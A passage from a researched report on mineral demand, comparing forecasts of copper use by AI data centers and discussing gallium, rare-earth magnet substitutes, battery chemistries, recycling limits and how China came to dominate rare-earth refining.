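Demand then rises again because S&P Global assumes a "robotics new wave", in which robots, self-driving cars and other new uses of AI require many more data centers. The forecasters modeled it by repeating the pattern of construction that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022, this time starting in 2037. The new wave accounts for 1.1 million tonnes in 2040. Without it, data centers would use 1.4 million tonnes that year, less than in 2030. The increase to 2030 reflects a building boom that is already under way, but there is little evidence for the later one beyond the analogy with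 ChatGPT. (The copper in humanoid robots themselves would come on top of the 42.3 million tonnes.)

S&P Global also gives a range of 1.7 to 2.7 million tonnes for 2040. The low case assumes less construction in countries with weak grids or slow permitting, and the high case assumes that better cooling frees up power and that robotics grows faster. Both cases keep the copper intensity of each type of data center constant, so the range understates the uncertainty. The central forecast also assumes that power supply will keep up with data centers' needs.

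Data centers account for only a tenth of the growth in copper demand between 2025 and 2040, or 1.4 million tonnes. Electric vehicles add 3.7 million tonnes.

### Why estimates for 2026 differ

Kpler, a commodity data company, estimates in *Copper: the perfect squeeze?* (2026) that data centers completed in 2026 will contain 300,000 to 700,000 tonnes of copper. It assumes 15 to 20 gigawatts of new capacity, with 27 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Multiplying these figures gives 405,000 to 800,000 tonnes, so Kpler's central figure of about 500,000 tonnes may be a little low. Kpler estimates that work on the grid will take another 300,000 to 500,000 tonnes.

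S&P Global's estimate of 1.2 million tonnes for 2026 is far higher because it includes power lines and renewable power plants. The company counted 20 gigawatts of new data centers in 2025. At 32 to 39 tonnes per megawatt, these would contain roughly 640,000 to 780,000 tonnes, leaving 300,000 to 500,000 for the power supply. The two companies' estimates therefore roughly agree when they cover the same things.

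| Estimate | Copper | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | 0.7 million t in total to 2030 | data centers and their internal power systems |
| Kpler | 0.3–0.7 million t in 2026 | data centers |
| Kpler, with grid | 0.6–1.2 million t in 2026 | data centers and grid work |
| S&P Global | 1.2 million t in 2026 | data centers, power lines and renewable power plants |

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware, is the outlier. It averages about 140,000 tonnes of copper a year over five years. Wood Mackenzie also expects 15 to 20 gigawatts of new capacity a year, so its estimate implies only 7 to 9 tonnes per megawatt, about a fifth of S&P Global's figure for AI sites. The two firms must either disagree about how much copper the buildings contain or count very different things as part of a data center.

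Estimates for the grid vary even more. Wood Mackenzie thinks that new power lines for data centers could take as much as 5 million tonnes of copper by 2030, while CRU, another consultancy, attributes about 1.1 million tonnes to them. Part of the problem is deciding how much of the grid's copper to assign to data centers. A new substation may serve both a data center and a town, and the utility may have planned to build it anyway. S&P Global assigns data centers a share of grid copper in proportion to the electricity they use, then subtracts that share from its grid total to avoid double counting.

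In a model from the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, an even greater share of the copper is outside the data center. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mineral demand from AI data centers*, estimate demand for 20 materials from 2025 to 2035. According to the summary in Metal Radar's *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers*, they divide the equipment into three layers: the grid, the site's power and cooling systems, and the servers. For each component, they estimate the kilograms of each material per megawatt of capacity, or per megawatt-hour for energy storage such as batteries. They then apply these figures to the expected growth of data centers.

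The model separates new AI training sites, new sites that run trained models, and data centers from before 2025, because their equipment differs. It also accounts for changes in technology over time. For example, if operators switch to cobalt-free batteries, the cobalt needed per megawatt-hour falls in later years.

Copper makes up 82 to 83% of the total weight of the 20 materials, and the grid takes 64% of the copper. In S&P Global's forecast for 2040, power lines and power plants take 1.0 of the 2.5 million tonnes, or 40%. The one-gigawatt campus has 39,000 tonnes of copper on site, so the power system would need another 26,000 tonnes if its share of the total is 40%, or another 69,000 tonnes if its share is 64%.

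More recent research by Wood Mackenzie is broadly consistent with the Payne model. Jardim (2026), in *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*, reports the firm's estimate that the whole system needs three to four times as much metal as the data center alone. On-site power generation roughly doubles the amount, and the grid accounts for the rest. The estimate combines copper with aluminum, the main metal in overhead power lines, so the multiple for copper alone could be quite different.

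### Will companies build all of these data centers?

All of these estimates depend on how many data centers companies finish. In *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026) argue that copper buyers and producers have paid too much attention to announcements. They estimate that only 35 to 50% of announced capacity arrives on time, and they call much of it "bragawatts". Ansar and Lezak are at Oxford University's Smith School, and Wolf is at Marex, the commodities broker that funded the research.

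They give several reasons for the gap. Developers often request grid connections at several sites for one project because joining the queue is cheap. Some companies announce more than they intend to build in order to impress investors or discourage competitors. Even serious projects run late, because builders can finish a data center in 18 to 24 months, but the average wait for a US grid connection was more than four years between 2018 and 2023.

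The evidence given for the 35 to 50% figure is weaker than the explanation given for the delays. It consists of four comparisons of expected and delivered capacity, mostly from 2024, and in three of them the delivered share was above 50%.

| Market | Delivered share of expected capacity | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 58% | "expected" means capacity under construction, which may not have been due that year |
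| Europe's core markets | 52% | counts deliveries only through the third quarter |
| Europe | 70% | spans two years |
| Asia-Pacific | 38% | compares one year with the average growth forecast through 2030 |

Ansar and colleagues also estimate that data center construction used only 100,000 to 150,000 tonnes of copper in 2023–2025, compared with the 300,000 tonnes a year that forecasts imply for the late 2020s. They don't explain this estimate, and it looks much too low, especially if it is meant to cover all three years. At the 26 tonnes per megawatt they quote for the Chicago building, that much copper would be enough for only 4 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity. Their table shows about 4 gigawatts delivered in roughly one year, and S&P Global counts 20 gigawatts in 2025 alone.

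Their broader warning still applies to anyone who multiplies announced megawatts by copper per megawatt. It applies less to Kpler, which starts from the capacity it expects companies to finish. S&P Global falls in between because it forecasts completed capacity but assumes there will be enough power for it.

A delayed project still needs copper. Ansar and colleagues acknowledge that other industries, including US solar power, fell short of forecasts for years and then caught up quickly. They also note that the big cloud companies have enough cash to wait and that delays could prevent a glut of data centers. But if a mining company expands on schedule and demand arrives three years late, the company could lose a lot of money while it waits.

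### Could each data center need less copper?

Reuters columnist Andy Home raises a second doubt in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*. Even if companies build everything they plan, design changes could reduce the copper in each data center.

Operators are already replacing the copper cables that carry data between racks with optical fiber, which S&P Global estimates could save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. That is more than a tenth of the copper in an AI site, and about twice the increase that the shift toward AI facilities would cause by 2035, though S&P Global calls the effect limited.

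The other change is a higher voltage. The power a wire delivers equals the voltage times the current, and the current determines how thick the wire has to be, so raising the voltage lets the same wire deliver more power. The chip company Nvidia wants to move data centers to 800 volts, at which a wire of the same thickness can carry 157% more power than in traditional lower-voltage systems. Those wires would then need about 60% less copper to deliver the same power. Nvidia says that powering its future racks at traditional voltages would take an unsustainable amount of copper.

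The 60% saving applies only to the wires that switch to the higher voltage. Transformers, cooling equipment and backup generators would still need their copper, so the saving for a whole data center would be much smaller. Nvidia also wants the higher voltage so it can fit more computing power into each rack. If this makes AI cheaper and leads companies to build more data centers, total copper use could still rise.

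### A small share of demand, a larger share of growth

Data centers could affect the copper market more than their share of demand suggests, because increasing the copper supply is harder than maintaining it. Kpler expects world demand to grow by only about 450,000 tonnes in 2026. It expects data center construction to use about the same amount, which is less than 2% of total demand.

The comparison is somewhat misleading because data center construction also used copper in 2025, and only the increase from that year contributes to the growth in world demand. If construction uses 500,000 tonnes in 2026 and is growing by 15 to 20% a year, roughly the rate at which Kpler says total capacity is growing, the increase is about 65,000 to 85,000 tonnes, or 14 to 19% of the growth in world demand. S&P Global's figures, which include the power supply, give a similar share of about an eighth.

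An eighth or a fifth of the growth is still far more than data centers' share of total demand. Data center builders will keep buying copper when the price rises, because it is a small part of their costs. If copper runs short, makers of cheaper products such as air conditioners will have to use less or switch to aluminum.

Copper prices in late 2026 offer some evidence that traders care about AI demand, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Copper fell by more than 14% in London in November, its largest monthly drop in almost 15 years, and was more than 18% below its September peak of $14,875 a tonne (钟, 2026, *国际铜价11月跌幅超过14%，创近15年来最大单月跌幅*). MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) cites growing doubts about how much AI construction will raise demand, as well as US tariff plans, weak demand in China and the prospect of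 higher US interest rates. Chinese buyers were still paying unusually high premiums for immediate delivery, so the fall in prices probably reflected changed expectations more than a sudden surplus of metal.

### Gallium, germanium, tantalum and tin

The metals in a data center's electronics weigh far less than its copper. Even silicon, the main material in chips, amounts to about 30 tonnes per gigawatt, according to Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth*. That is less than a thousandth of the weight of the copper. But several of the metals used in small amounts have few good substitutes.

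Gallium is used in the lasers in optical links and in power converters, which change voltage by switching the current on and off many thousands of times a second. Gallium nitride chips waste less energy with each switch than silicon chips do. Germanium in the glass core of an optical fiber bends light inward so that the signal doesn't leak out.

Tantalum capacitors on a circuit board store a little charge and release it when a processor suddenly needs more power. Inside the chips, thin layers of tantalum keep the copper wiring from seeping into the silicon. Tin is the main ingredient of solder, which attaches the chips and other components to the board. Tin cost $39,865 a tonne on December 4, more than three times as much as copper. Almost all electronics contain tin, so data centers compete for it with every other buyer of circuit boards.

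FP Analytics (2025) reports that the IEA expects data center growth to add as much as 11% to world gallium demand by 2030, compared with about 2% for copper and 3% for rare earths. Gallium is a by-product of aluminum production, so a higher price does little to increase supply. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium.

Lux Research finds that data centers need 10% or less of annual world production of nearly all their materials, and expects supply to be sufficient even if that demand doubles. Home, however, thinks gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to delay construction, because Western buyers have struggled to get either metal since China restricted exports in 2023. Both could be right, because Lux Research compares demand with total world production, which includes metal that American and European chipmakers may be unable to buy.

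The designs that save copper could also make this problem worse. Replacing copper cables with optical fiber requires more germanium, and 800-volt power systems need new converters, which may contain gallium nitride. Data centers would then depend less on copper, which many countries mine, and more on germanium and gallium, which come largely from China.

The Payne model also suggests that the total amount of each material is a poor guide to risk, because shortages are most likely in specific processed forms. A chipmaker, for example, needs high-purity gallium and cannot use the aluminum ore that contains it. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (2026), by the same researchers, concludes that electrical equipment and processing capacity limit construction more than chips do. Transformer cores need a special electrical steel that few companies make, and Ansar and colleagues report delivery waits of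 two to three years. A developer who bought all 39,000 tonnes of copper for a campus now could still have to wait until 2029 for the transformers.

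## Can engineers use less of these metals, or recycle them?

Manufacturers can already make strong magnets without dysprosium and batteries without cobalt, and they could probably use weaker, cheaper magnets in most of a robot's larger joints. These changes can add weight or heat, or shorten running time, and after past price spikes the biggest reductions in metal use took five years or more. Recycling will supply little metal while robot production grows quickly, because there will be few old robots to recycle.

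### Smaller motors and higher gear ratios

A motor's size and the amount of magnet in it depend mostly on its torque (turning force). A gearbox that slows the rotation tenfold multiplies the torque almost tenfold, so a small, fast motor can do the work of a large, slow one. Switching from very little gearing to high gear ratios would move a robot from the top of Alden's range of magnet weights to the bottom, saving about 0.7 kg of NdPr per robot.

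Precision gears are expensive, though Alden argues that Western robot makers can get enough of them. A high gear ratio also makes a joint harder to push backward, because the motor's effective inertia at the joint grows with the square of that ratio. When the robot's foot hits the ground, the leg yields less and the gear teeth absorb more of the shock.

Robots with little gearing avoid this problem but need very strong motors. *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton* (2020) describes a 274 g neodymium-magnet motor that produces about 11 times as much torque per kilogram as a standard commercial motor. The magnets explain only part of the difference, since the motor also has a more suitable shape and winding.

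Designing the motor and gears together for a particular task can also help. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes an actuator optimized for jumping that has about 68% more rated torque per kilogram than a common commercial one. Its top speed is lower, but jumping doesn't need the extra speed. Carmakers' suppliers are also trying faster motors. ZF's new drive spins at up to 30,000 revolutions per minute, partly to use less magnet material, according to Heptinstall's *Ultra-fast 30,000-rpm motor can make your future EV lighter and cheaper* (2026).

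### Ferrite magnets and motors without magnets

Ferrite is a cheap ceramic made mostly of iron oxide. Ferrite magnets are about a third as strong as neodymium ones, so a motor that relied on them alone would have to be three times as large, according to All About Industries' *Japan is searching for engines without rare earths*.

Engineers can avoid most of that penalty by cutting curved slots into the iron of the rotor, the part that spins, so that magnetism passes through it more easily in some directions than in others. The rotor then turns to line up with the coils' magnetic field, as a compass needle does, and the ferrite only has to add to this force. The Japanese supplier Astemo has designed a 180-kilowatt car motor that works this way and plans to start selling it in 2030. Astemo's *Driving a sustainable future with rare-earth-free motors* says the motor is about 30% larger and heavier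 than a neodymium motor.

Alden also estimates that ferrite motors for robots would be about 30% heavier for the same torque, and thinks they would probably work in most joints. If a 60 kg robot had 10 kg of motors, switching to ferrite would add 3 kg. This may be optimistic, because Astemo's motor needs more current and relies on oil around its coils to remove the heat. AMDT Lab, a motor research group in Guangzhou, says heat already severely limits how long humanoids can do heavy work. Several robots in a 2026 humanoid marathon had active cooling.

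Other motors have no magnets. Some use only a shaped iron rotor, while others send current through the rotor to create its magnetic field. Autocar Professional's *EV Motor Supply Chains Shift Away From Rare Earth Reliance* notes that carmakers already sell cars with the second type. Both types suit robots poorly because robots often have to hold a pose. Any motor needs current to hold up a load, but a magnet-free motor needs extra current to maintain its magnetic field. A robot standing with bent knees would therefore drain its battery faster and produce more heat.

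Magnet-free motors could still help robot makers indirectly if carmakers use them. Each one that replaces a neodymium motor in a battery-electric car frees about 1.8 kg of magnets, more than half of what a typical humanoid needs.

### Magnets with little or no dysprosium

In grain-boundary diffusion, manufacturers coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it, and the metal seeps in between the magnet's crystal grains. This works because a hot magnet starts to lose its magnetism at the surfaces of those grains. The metal travels only a few millimeters, so the method works best on thin magnets.

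Arnold Magnetics' *The Important Role of Dysprosium* (2017) reports that diffusion cut the heavy rare earth content of SH-grade magnets from over 4% to about 2%. Many companies now sell magnets made this way, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Dysprosium 2.0*. The estimate of 57 g of dysprosium per robot already assumes this reduction.

Some Japanese companies have made neodymium magnets without heavy rare earths. Honda (2016) and Daido Steel put one in the motor of a hybrid minivan, the Freed. Proterial, a large magnet maker, has developed two more for electric cars, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial Develops Heavy-Rare-Earth-Free Neo Sintered Magnet for EV Motors*. The first resists demagnetizing fields of at least 1,671 kiloamperes per meter, and Proterial has supplied samples from its production plant. The second resists 1,830, and Proterial planned to offer samples from April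 2026.

Both of Proterial's magnets exceed the usual threshold for an SH magnet, which is about 1,600 kiloamperes per meter. SH is the more heat-resistant of the two grades that Alden assumes for robot joints. If that assumption is right, robots may not need any dysprosium or terbium, although they would still need NdPr.

Production capacity is the main obstacle. Proterial makes 2,500 to 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year for car motors, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions*. That would be enough for fewer than a million robots, even if all the magnets were free of heavy rare earths and none went to carmakers. Benchmark expects limited substitution in the short term, although it reports that Proterial is expanding production of the new magnets during 2026.

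### Iron nitride

*Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* (2023) reports that few magnets have a strength between ferrite and rare earth magnets, so designers often buy a stronger magnet than they need. Iron nitride magnets could fill this gap, since they contain no rare earths and can be much stronger than ferrite.

Iron nitride loses its magnetism easily. Kesten, Brodatzki and Doppelbauer describe it in *Considerations on Iron Nitride Enabled Rare Earth Free Hybrid Variable Flux Machines* as an experimental technology that resists demagnetization about as well as good ferrite. They add that researchers measured its best properties in extremely thin films rather than solid blocks. In one motor they simulated, a magnet began to demagnetize at about 68% of maximum torque. That would be a serious fault in a robot, which needs its highest torque when it lands or catches itself. But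 the paper is about motors that demagnetize their magnets on purpose, so another design might protect the magnets better.

The American company Niron Magnetics is building a factory to make 1,500 tonnes of rare-earth-free magnets a year, equal to only about 0.5% of current NdFeB magnet production. It is due to open in early 2027, according to Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026), and Niron expects to start building a second plant, for 10,000 tonnes, in 2028. In 2024, Niron had expected the first plant to open in 2026. Honda invested in the company in September 2026 (Leggett, *Honda invests in US-based rare-earth-free magnet company*, 2026). Niron and a partner have also shown prototype motors meant for cars and robots, according to S&P Global's *Niron Magnetics and Bimotal team up for rare-earth-free EV motors*.

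| Option | Rare earths saved | Main drawback | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher gear ratios | up to about half | stiffer joints, costly gears | on sale in robots |
| Grain-boundary diffusion | about half of the Dy | works best on thin magnets | on sale |
| NdFeB without Dy or Tb | all heavy rare earths | few suppliers | in Honda hybrids since 2016; newer types expanding |
| Ferrite | all | about 30% heavier, more heat | on sale for scooters; Astemo's car motor due in 2030 |
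| No magnets | all | extra current to hold a pose | on sale in cars |
| Iron nitride | all | demagnetizes easily | prototypes |

The scooter motors come from Conifer, a startup that cannot keep up with demand, according to TechSpot's *BMW, GM, and startups are rethinking EV motors to reduce rare-earth dependence*.

### Why hands are the hardest case

A robot's thigh may fit a motor 30% larger, but its fingers have almost no spare room. Other magnets need at least five times the volume of NdFeB to do the same job, according to *Net Shape 3D Printed NdFeB Permanent Magnet* (2016). Small motors also have less surface to shed heat, so engineers cannot simply increase the current.

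The elbow and shoulder also have to lift any extra weight in the hand at the end of a long arm. Some designers put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, which gives more room but adds friction and parts that wear out. Hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so a company could keep neodymium there, use ferrite in the hips and knees, and still save most of the rare earths.

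### Batteries without cobalt or lithium

Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells replace the nickel and cobalt in the positive electrode with iron and phosphate, but they still need lithium. Sodium-ion cells work much like lithium-ion cells, but sodium carries the charge. They can also use aluminum foil where lithium-ion cells need copper.

Both types store less energy per kilogram. The table compares typical cells for a 2.5 kWh robot battery. The energy figures are approximate, and the best cells of each type exceed them.

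| Cell | Cobalt | Lithium | Energy per kg | Weight of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-nickel | 0.25 kg | 0.25 kg | 250 Wh | 10 kg |
| LFP | none | 0.25 kg | 170 Wh | 15 kg |
| Sodium-ion | none | none | 150 Wh | 17 kg |

A robot that switched from high-nickel to LFP cells would have to carry about 5 kg more or run for about a third less time between charges. With sodium-ion cells, it would carry 7 kg more or lose 40% of its running time. This may not matter much for a warehouse robot that can swap batteries. Robots use so little lithium that saving it gives their makers little reason to choose sodium-ion. Data centers can use either LFP or sodium-ion batteries for backup power, because those batteries stay in one place.

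### Aluminum in place of copper

Aluminum conducts about 61% as well as copper, so an aluminum wire needs a cross-section about 64% larger to carry the same current with the same losses. Because aluminum is much less dense, the thicker wire weighs about half as much. Replacing a third of the 39,000 tonnes of copper in a one-gigawatt AI campus with aluminum would save 13,000 tonnes of copper and use about 6,500 tonnes of aluminum.

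Aluminum can replace copper most easily in power lines and large cables. It forms an insulating oxide and slowly deforms under pressure, so electricians need special connectors to keep joints from loosening and overheating. The extra thickness of aluminum conductors can be a bigger problem inside a crowded cabinet or transformer. Aluminum is a third way for data centers to save copper, alongside optical fiber and 800-volt power.

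Motors have little room for the thicker wire that aluminum needs, so aluminum coils usually mean less torque or a bigger motor. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFAM is nevertheless developing a production process for motors with aluminum coils and no rare earths (Dobler, 2026, *Fraunhofer IFAM forscht in Dresden an E-Motoren ohne Seltene Erden*). In a robot's wiring, aluminum would save perhaps a kilogram of weight, but it breaks sooner than copper when a joint bends it thousands of times.

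### How much recycling can supply

Recycled metal comes from products that people bought years ago, when the market was smaller. Suppose demand grows by a share *g* each year, products last *T* years, and recyclers recover a share *r* of the metal. Demand *T* years ago was (1 + *g*)^(−*T*) times today's demand, so recycling can meet this share of current demand:

*r*(1 + *g*)^(−*T*)

The table uses a life of seven years and compares an excellent recycling system, which recovers 80% of the metal, with one that recovers 30%.

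| Growth in demand per year | 80% recovered | 30% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% |
| 5% | 57% | 21% |
| 20% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% |

In its latest forecast, Goldman Sachs expects robot production to grow by about 49% a year between 2030 and 2035. At that rate, robots scrapped after seven years would supply only about 5% of the metal for new ones, even with excellent recycling. If robots lasted ten years, they would supply between 1% and 2%. Recycling would supply a much larger share once growth slows.

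Two things could improve on the formula's result. Robot makers can buy metal recycled from cars, hard drives and wind turbines, which have older and larger markets than robots do. New products may also need less metal than the old ones being recycled. Nissan has cut the heavy rare earths in its Leaf motor by more than 90% since 2010, so one scrapped early motor contains enough of them for about ten new motors.

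Actual recovery of magnet metal is far below 80%. Kesten and colleagues say that manufacturers and recyclers recover only small amounts of rare earths, and a widely repeated estimate from around 2011 was less than 1%. Factories recycle much of the waste from cutting new magnets, but this recovers no metal from old products.

Cost is a large part of the problem with recycling. A typical humanoid contains $90 worth of rare earths spread over some 40 motors, or a little over $2 per motor. To recover them, somebody has to open each motor and remove magnets that are often glued in place.

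Mitsubishi Electric began recovering magnets from old air conditioners in June 2026. According to All About Industries, the company says recycled material can provide about 35% of the rare earths needed for an air conditioner. Air conditioners are a favorable case because people have been buying them in large numbers for decades. Japan is also backing Caremag, a plant in southwestern France that is due to open in early 2027 and could eventually meet a fifth of Japan's demand for heavy rare earths. *Japan, France push to secure rare-earth supply beyond China* (Wang, 2026) describes the plant as a recycling project, but some of its metal will come from mined concentrate.

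Battery recyclers can recover most of the cobalt and nickel that reaches them, but lithium is harder to recover. The European Union's 2023 battery regulation set targets of recovering 90% of cobalt and 50% of lithium by the end of 2027. These targets apply only to batteries that arrive at a recycling plant. If owners returned 60% of robot batteries and the plant recovered half of the lithium, *r* would be 30%. The spread of LFP batteries makes recycling less profitable because they contain no cobalt or nickel to sell.

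### What manufacturers did after past price spikes

The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 to $2,377 per kilogram between January 2009 and August 2011, according to Adamas Intelligence. Some users soon found ways to use less rare earth material. Physics Today's *Smarter use of rare earths* explains that most designs had included a little extra dysprosium for safety because it was cheap. Some oil refiners stopped using rare earth catalysts and accepted slightly lower efficiency, according to an account quoted in Conversable Economist's *The rare earths shortage* (2015).

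Larger savings took much longer. Electric car magnets once contained as much as 11% dysprosium, at least twice today's share. Honda's magnet without heavy rare earths appeared in 2016, five years after the price peak. Nissan's cut of more than 90% took about 15 years and came mainly from better cooling. (SMM's *Nissan's New Leaf Motor Cuts Rare Earth Usage by Over 90%* (2026) applies the figure to all rare earths, but All About Industries applies it only to the heavy ones, which is more plausible for a motor that still uses neodymium magnets.)

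Carmakers also reversed some of their changes when prices fell. Cars with motors free of rare earths grew from less than 1% of electric car sales in 2010 to over 12% in late 2017, according to *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction*. Rare earth motors then regained nearly the whole market. A company that pays for a new motor design during a shortage can end up with a heavier car and no cost advantage a few years later.

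Japanese companies have done more than most to reduce their use of dysprosium, but Sugiyama and Suzuki's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026) reported that shortages of critical minerals were starting to affect the wider Japanese economy by July 2026. Needing less dysprosium doesn't help a factory that can't get any. Oxford Economics also expects more efficient designs and recycling to offer little protection against a sudden shock, because companies need time to invest in them and test the new parts (*Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare-earth magnet prices*, 2026).

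Battery makers cut their use of cobalt faster. Its price roughly quadrupled between early 2016 and spring 2018. At the time, many electric cars used batteries with equal parts nickel, manganese and cobalt, which needed about 0.35 kg of cobalt per kilowatt-hour. High-nickel cells reduced that to about 0.1 kg, and by 2024 cobalt-free lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells had almost half of the electric car market.

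The price of cobalt was only one reason for the change. LFP was also cheaper to make, and engineers had learned to pack the cells more tightly. The IEA has lowered its forecast of 2040 cobalt demand because LFP spread so quickly. Even so, the world uses more cobalt than it did in 2018, because sales of electric cars and electronics grew faster than the amount of cobalt in each battery fell.

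## Why is refining concentrated in China?

China refined about 85% of the world's rare earths in 2025. It is also the largest refiner of copper, lithium and cobalt, although other countries mine most of the ore. China took the lead in rare earths largely through low prices, state support and tolerance of pollution. It has kept that lead because refineries cost more to build and run elsewhere, and most of the engineers, equipment makers and customers are in China. Refineries also depend on supplies such as sulfur from the Persian Gulf, as the 2026 conflict in the Middle East showed.

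### How a plant separates rare earths

Refineries separate rare earths by solvent extraction, which uses two liquids that don't mix. *Separation of Adjacent Rare Earth Elements Using Solvent Extraction* (Lyon, 2016) describes how this works for neodymium and praseodymium, one of the hardest pairs to separate.

Operators first dissolve the rare earths in acid, usually hydrochloric. They pump the solution into a tank and stir in an oily liquid containing an extractant, a chemical that releases hydrogen ions and binds rare earth ions in their place. After two or three minutes, the mixture flows into a second chamber, where the oil floats to the top, carrying some of the rare earths with it.

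The extractant binds smaller ions more tightly, but a neodymium ion is less than 2% smaller than a praseodymium ion, so the preference is weak. Chemists measure it with the separation factor, the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium in the oil divided by the same ratio in the water. For this pair, it is only 1.5 to 1.6. At 1.5, if the water ends up with equal amounts of the two metals, the oil holds 60% neodymium and 40% praseodymium.

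To get a purer product, plants connect many tanks in a row and pump the oil and water through them in opposite directions. The oil picks up more neodymium in each tank, while praseodymium tends to stay in the water. Operators then wash the oil with a neodymium solution, which pushes out most of the remaining praseodymium. Finally, strong acid draws the neodymium back into water, and the oil returns to the start of the row.

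The water's acidity has to stay within narrow limits. Each rare earth ion that enters the oil releases three hydrogen ions into the water, which makes it more acidic. Doubling the acidity cuts the ratio of metal in the oil to metal in the water to an eighth. Plants therefore treat the extractant beforehand with a base such as sodium hydroxide or ammonia. Extracting a kilogram of neodymium takes about 0.8 kg of sodium hydroxide. The base is one of a plant's largest chemical costs, and it ends up in wastewater that the plant has to treat or dump.

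### Why the rows of tanks are so long

Suppose a plant wants 99.5% pure neodymium at one end of the row and 99.5% pure praseodymium at the other. The ratio of neodymium to praseodymium has to rise from 1:199 to 199:1, or about 39,600-fold. With a separation factor of 1.5, an ideal tank raises it by half, and 26 such tanks raise it about 38,000-fold. The minimum is therefore about 26 tanks for this one pair of metals. For a purity *p* at both ends and a separation factor *β*, the minimum number of tanks is:

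*n* = 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / ln *β*

| Separation factor | 99% pure | 99.5% pure | 99.9% pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23 tanks | 26 tanks | 34 tanks |
| 2 | 13 tanks | 15 tanks | 20 tanks |
| 10 | 4 tanks | 5 tanks | 6 tanks |

Real plants need more tanks than this formula gives because it assumes perfect mixing and a plant that feeds all its product back into the row, leaving nothing to sell. In one of Lyon's laboratory tests, 12 washing stages raised the neodymium content from 75% to over 99%, compared with an ideal minimum of about nine by the same reasoning.

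Ore also contains more than a dozen rare earths, and each split needs its own row of tanks. Lyon expects a plant that makes pure individual elements to need hundreds of stages, and *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) is consistent with that estimate. A plant that supplies only magnet makers can skip the hardest split, neodymium from praseodymium, because magnet makers buy the two mixed as NdPr. But it still has to remove the cerium and samarium. A plant that makes heavy rare earths has to separate terbium from dysprosium, whose ions also differ in size by less than 2%.

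Such a plant is expensive to start and difficult to control. The tanks hold a lot of oil and metal and take a long time to reach steady operation, and a change in the feed or acidity can upset one row after another. Engineers new to the business can't look up a good design because companies keep theirs secret. *Design of Multi-Stage Solvent Extraction Process for Separation of Rare Earth Elements* (2023), from the University of Kentucky, notes that almost all the published models it reviewed cover only one row. Its own model predicted 99.5% pure yttrium but only 85% pure lanthanum, and poor separation of neodymium, praseodymium and cerium.

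### How China took the lead

Mountain Pass in California was the main source of rare earths for decades, according to *China's Rare Earth Elements Industry* (Hurst, 2010). China built its mine at Bayan Obo in the 1950s to supply iron ore to a steel company in nearby Baotou. It began recovering rare earths there as a by-product later that decade, so iron covered much of the cost of digging.

The chemist Xu Guangxian did much to improve China's separation methods. He had worked on nuclear fuel for the country's atomic bomb program before the authorities accused him of spying and sent him to a labor camp during the Cultural Revolution. After returning to Peking University in 1972, he studied how to extract praseodymium, which China wanted for lasers. He adapted his earlier work to develop mathematical models of long rows of tanks, which let engineers calculate much of a plant's design in advance.

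The state supported the industry with research programs, two national laboratories that Xu founded and a special industrial zone in Baotou. Producers also benefited from generous tax breaks and cheap labor in the 1980s and 1990s, according to McDowell News' *A degree in rare earths?* Chinese output grew by an average of 40% a year between 1978 and 1989. As exports kept growing in the 1990s, world prices plunged. Foreign producers, including Mountain Pass's owner Molycorp, cut production or went out of business.

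Some US mines had closed earlier because of environmental rules, according to an interview in Eurasia Dispatch's *Unpacking China’s Rare Earth Empire*. But the Mountain Pass mine was still adding products in the 1980s, so cheap imports probably harmed it more than the rules did.

Magnet making moved to China soon afterward. A Molycorp executive told Hurst that the United States, Europe and Japan made 90% of the world's magnets in 1998. China made about half of all sintered magnets by 2005, and about three-quarters of neodymium magnets by 2009, according to Physics Today's *China's investment in rare-earth R&D* (2009).

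Chinese companies also bought foreign expertise. Two of them joined an American investment firm to buy Magnequench, a magnet maker that General Motors had founded in Indiana. The US government approved the sale after the buyers agreed to keep the company in the United States for at least five years. Hurst reports that the day after this agreement expired in 2002, Magnequench laid off its workers and moved to China with all its equipment.

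Lax enforcement of pollution rules kept costs down. According to the Chinese Society of Rare Earths, roasting ore in sulfuric acid creates about 75 cubic meters of acidic wastewater and a tonne of radioactive residue for each tonne of roasted ore. The rare earth companies around Baotou produced about ten million tonnes of wastewater a year and discharged most of it without effective treatment. Researchers later found contaminated groundwater around a major waste site there. In 2005, Xu himself warned that radioactive thorium was polluting the Yellow River, the main water source for about 150 million people.

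The leaching that miners used in the clay districts of southern China can also pollute soil and water with acid and radioactive waste, according to the IEA. Companies had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, because customers could buy from a cheaper competitor and the state owned the land under the factories and could take it back at any time.

*Rare Earths and Industry* (Bedford, 2025) attributes the concentration of refining in China to decades of deliberate state strategy, not just geology. Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, saw the potential in 1992, when he said, "There is oil in the Middle East; there is rare earth in China."

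But low prices were partly the result of weak government control. Many mines operated illegally, and smugglers took about 20,000 tonnes of rare earths out of China in 2008, a third of all the rare earths that left the country. Hurst writes that this smuggling kept prices low. State strategy therefore explains the laboratories, tax breaks and industrial zones better than it explains the fall in prices. The government has since consolidated the industry, and two companies now control nearly all of China's production, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Duopoly*.

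### Why the lead has lasted

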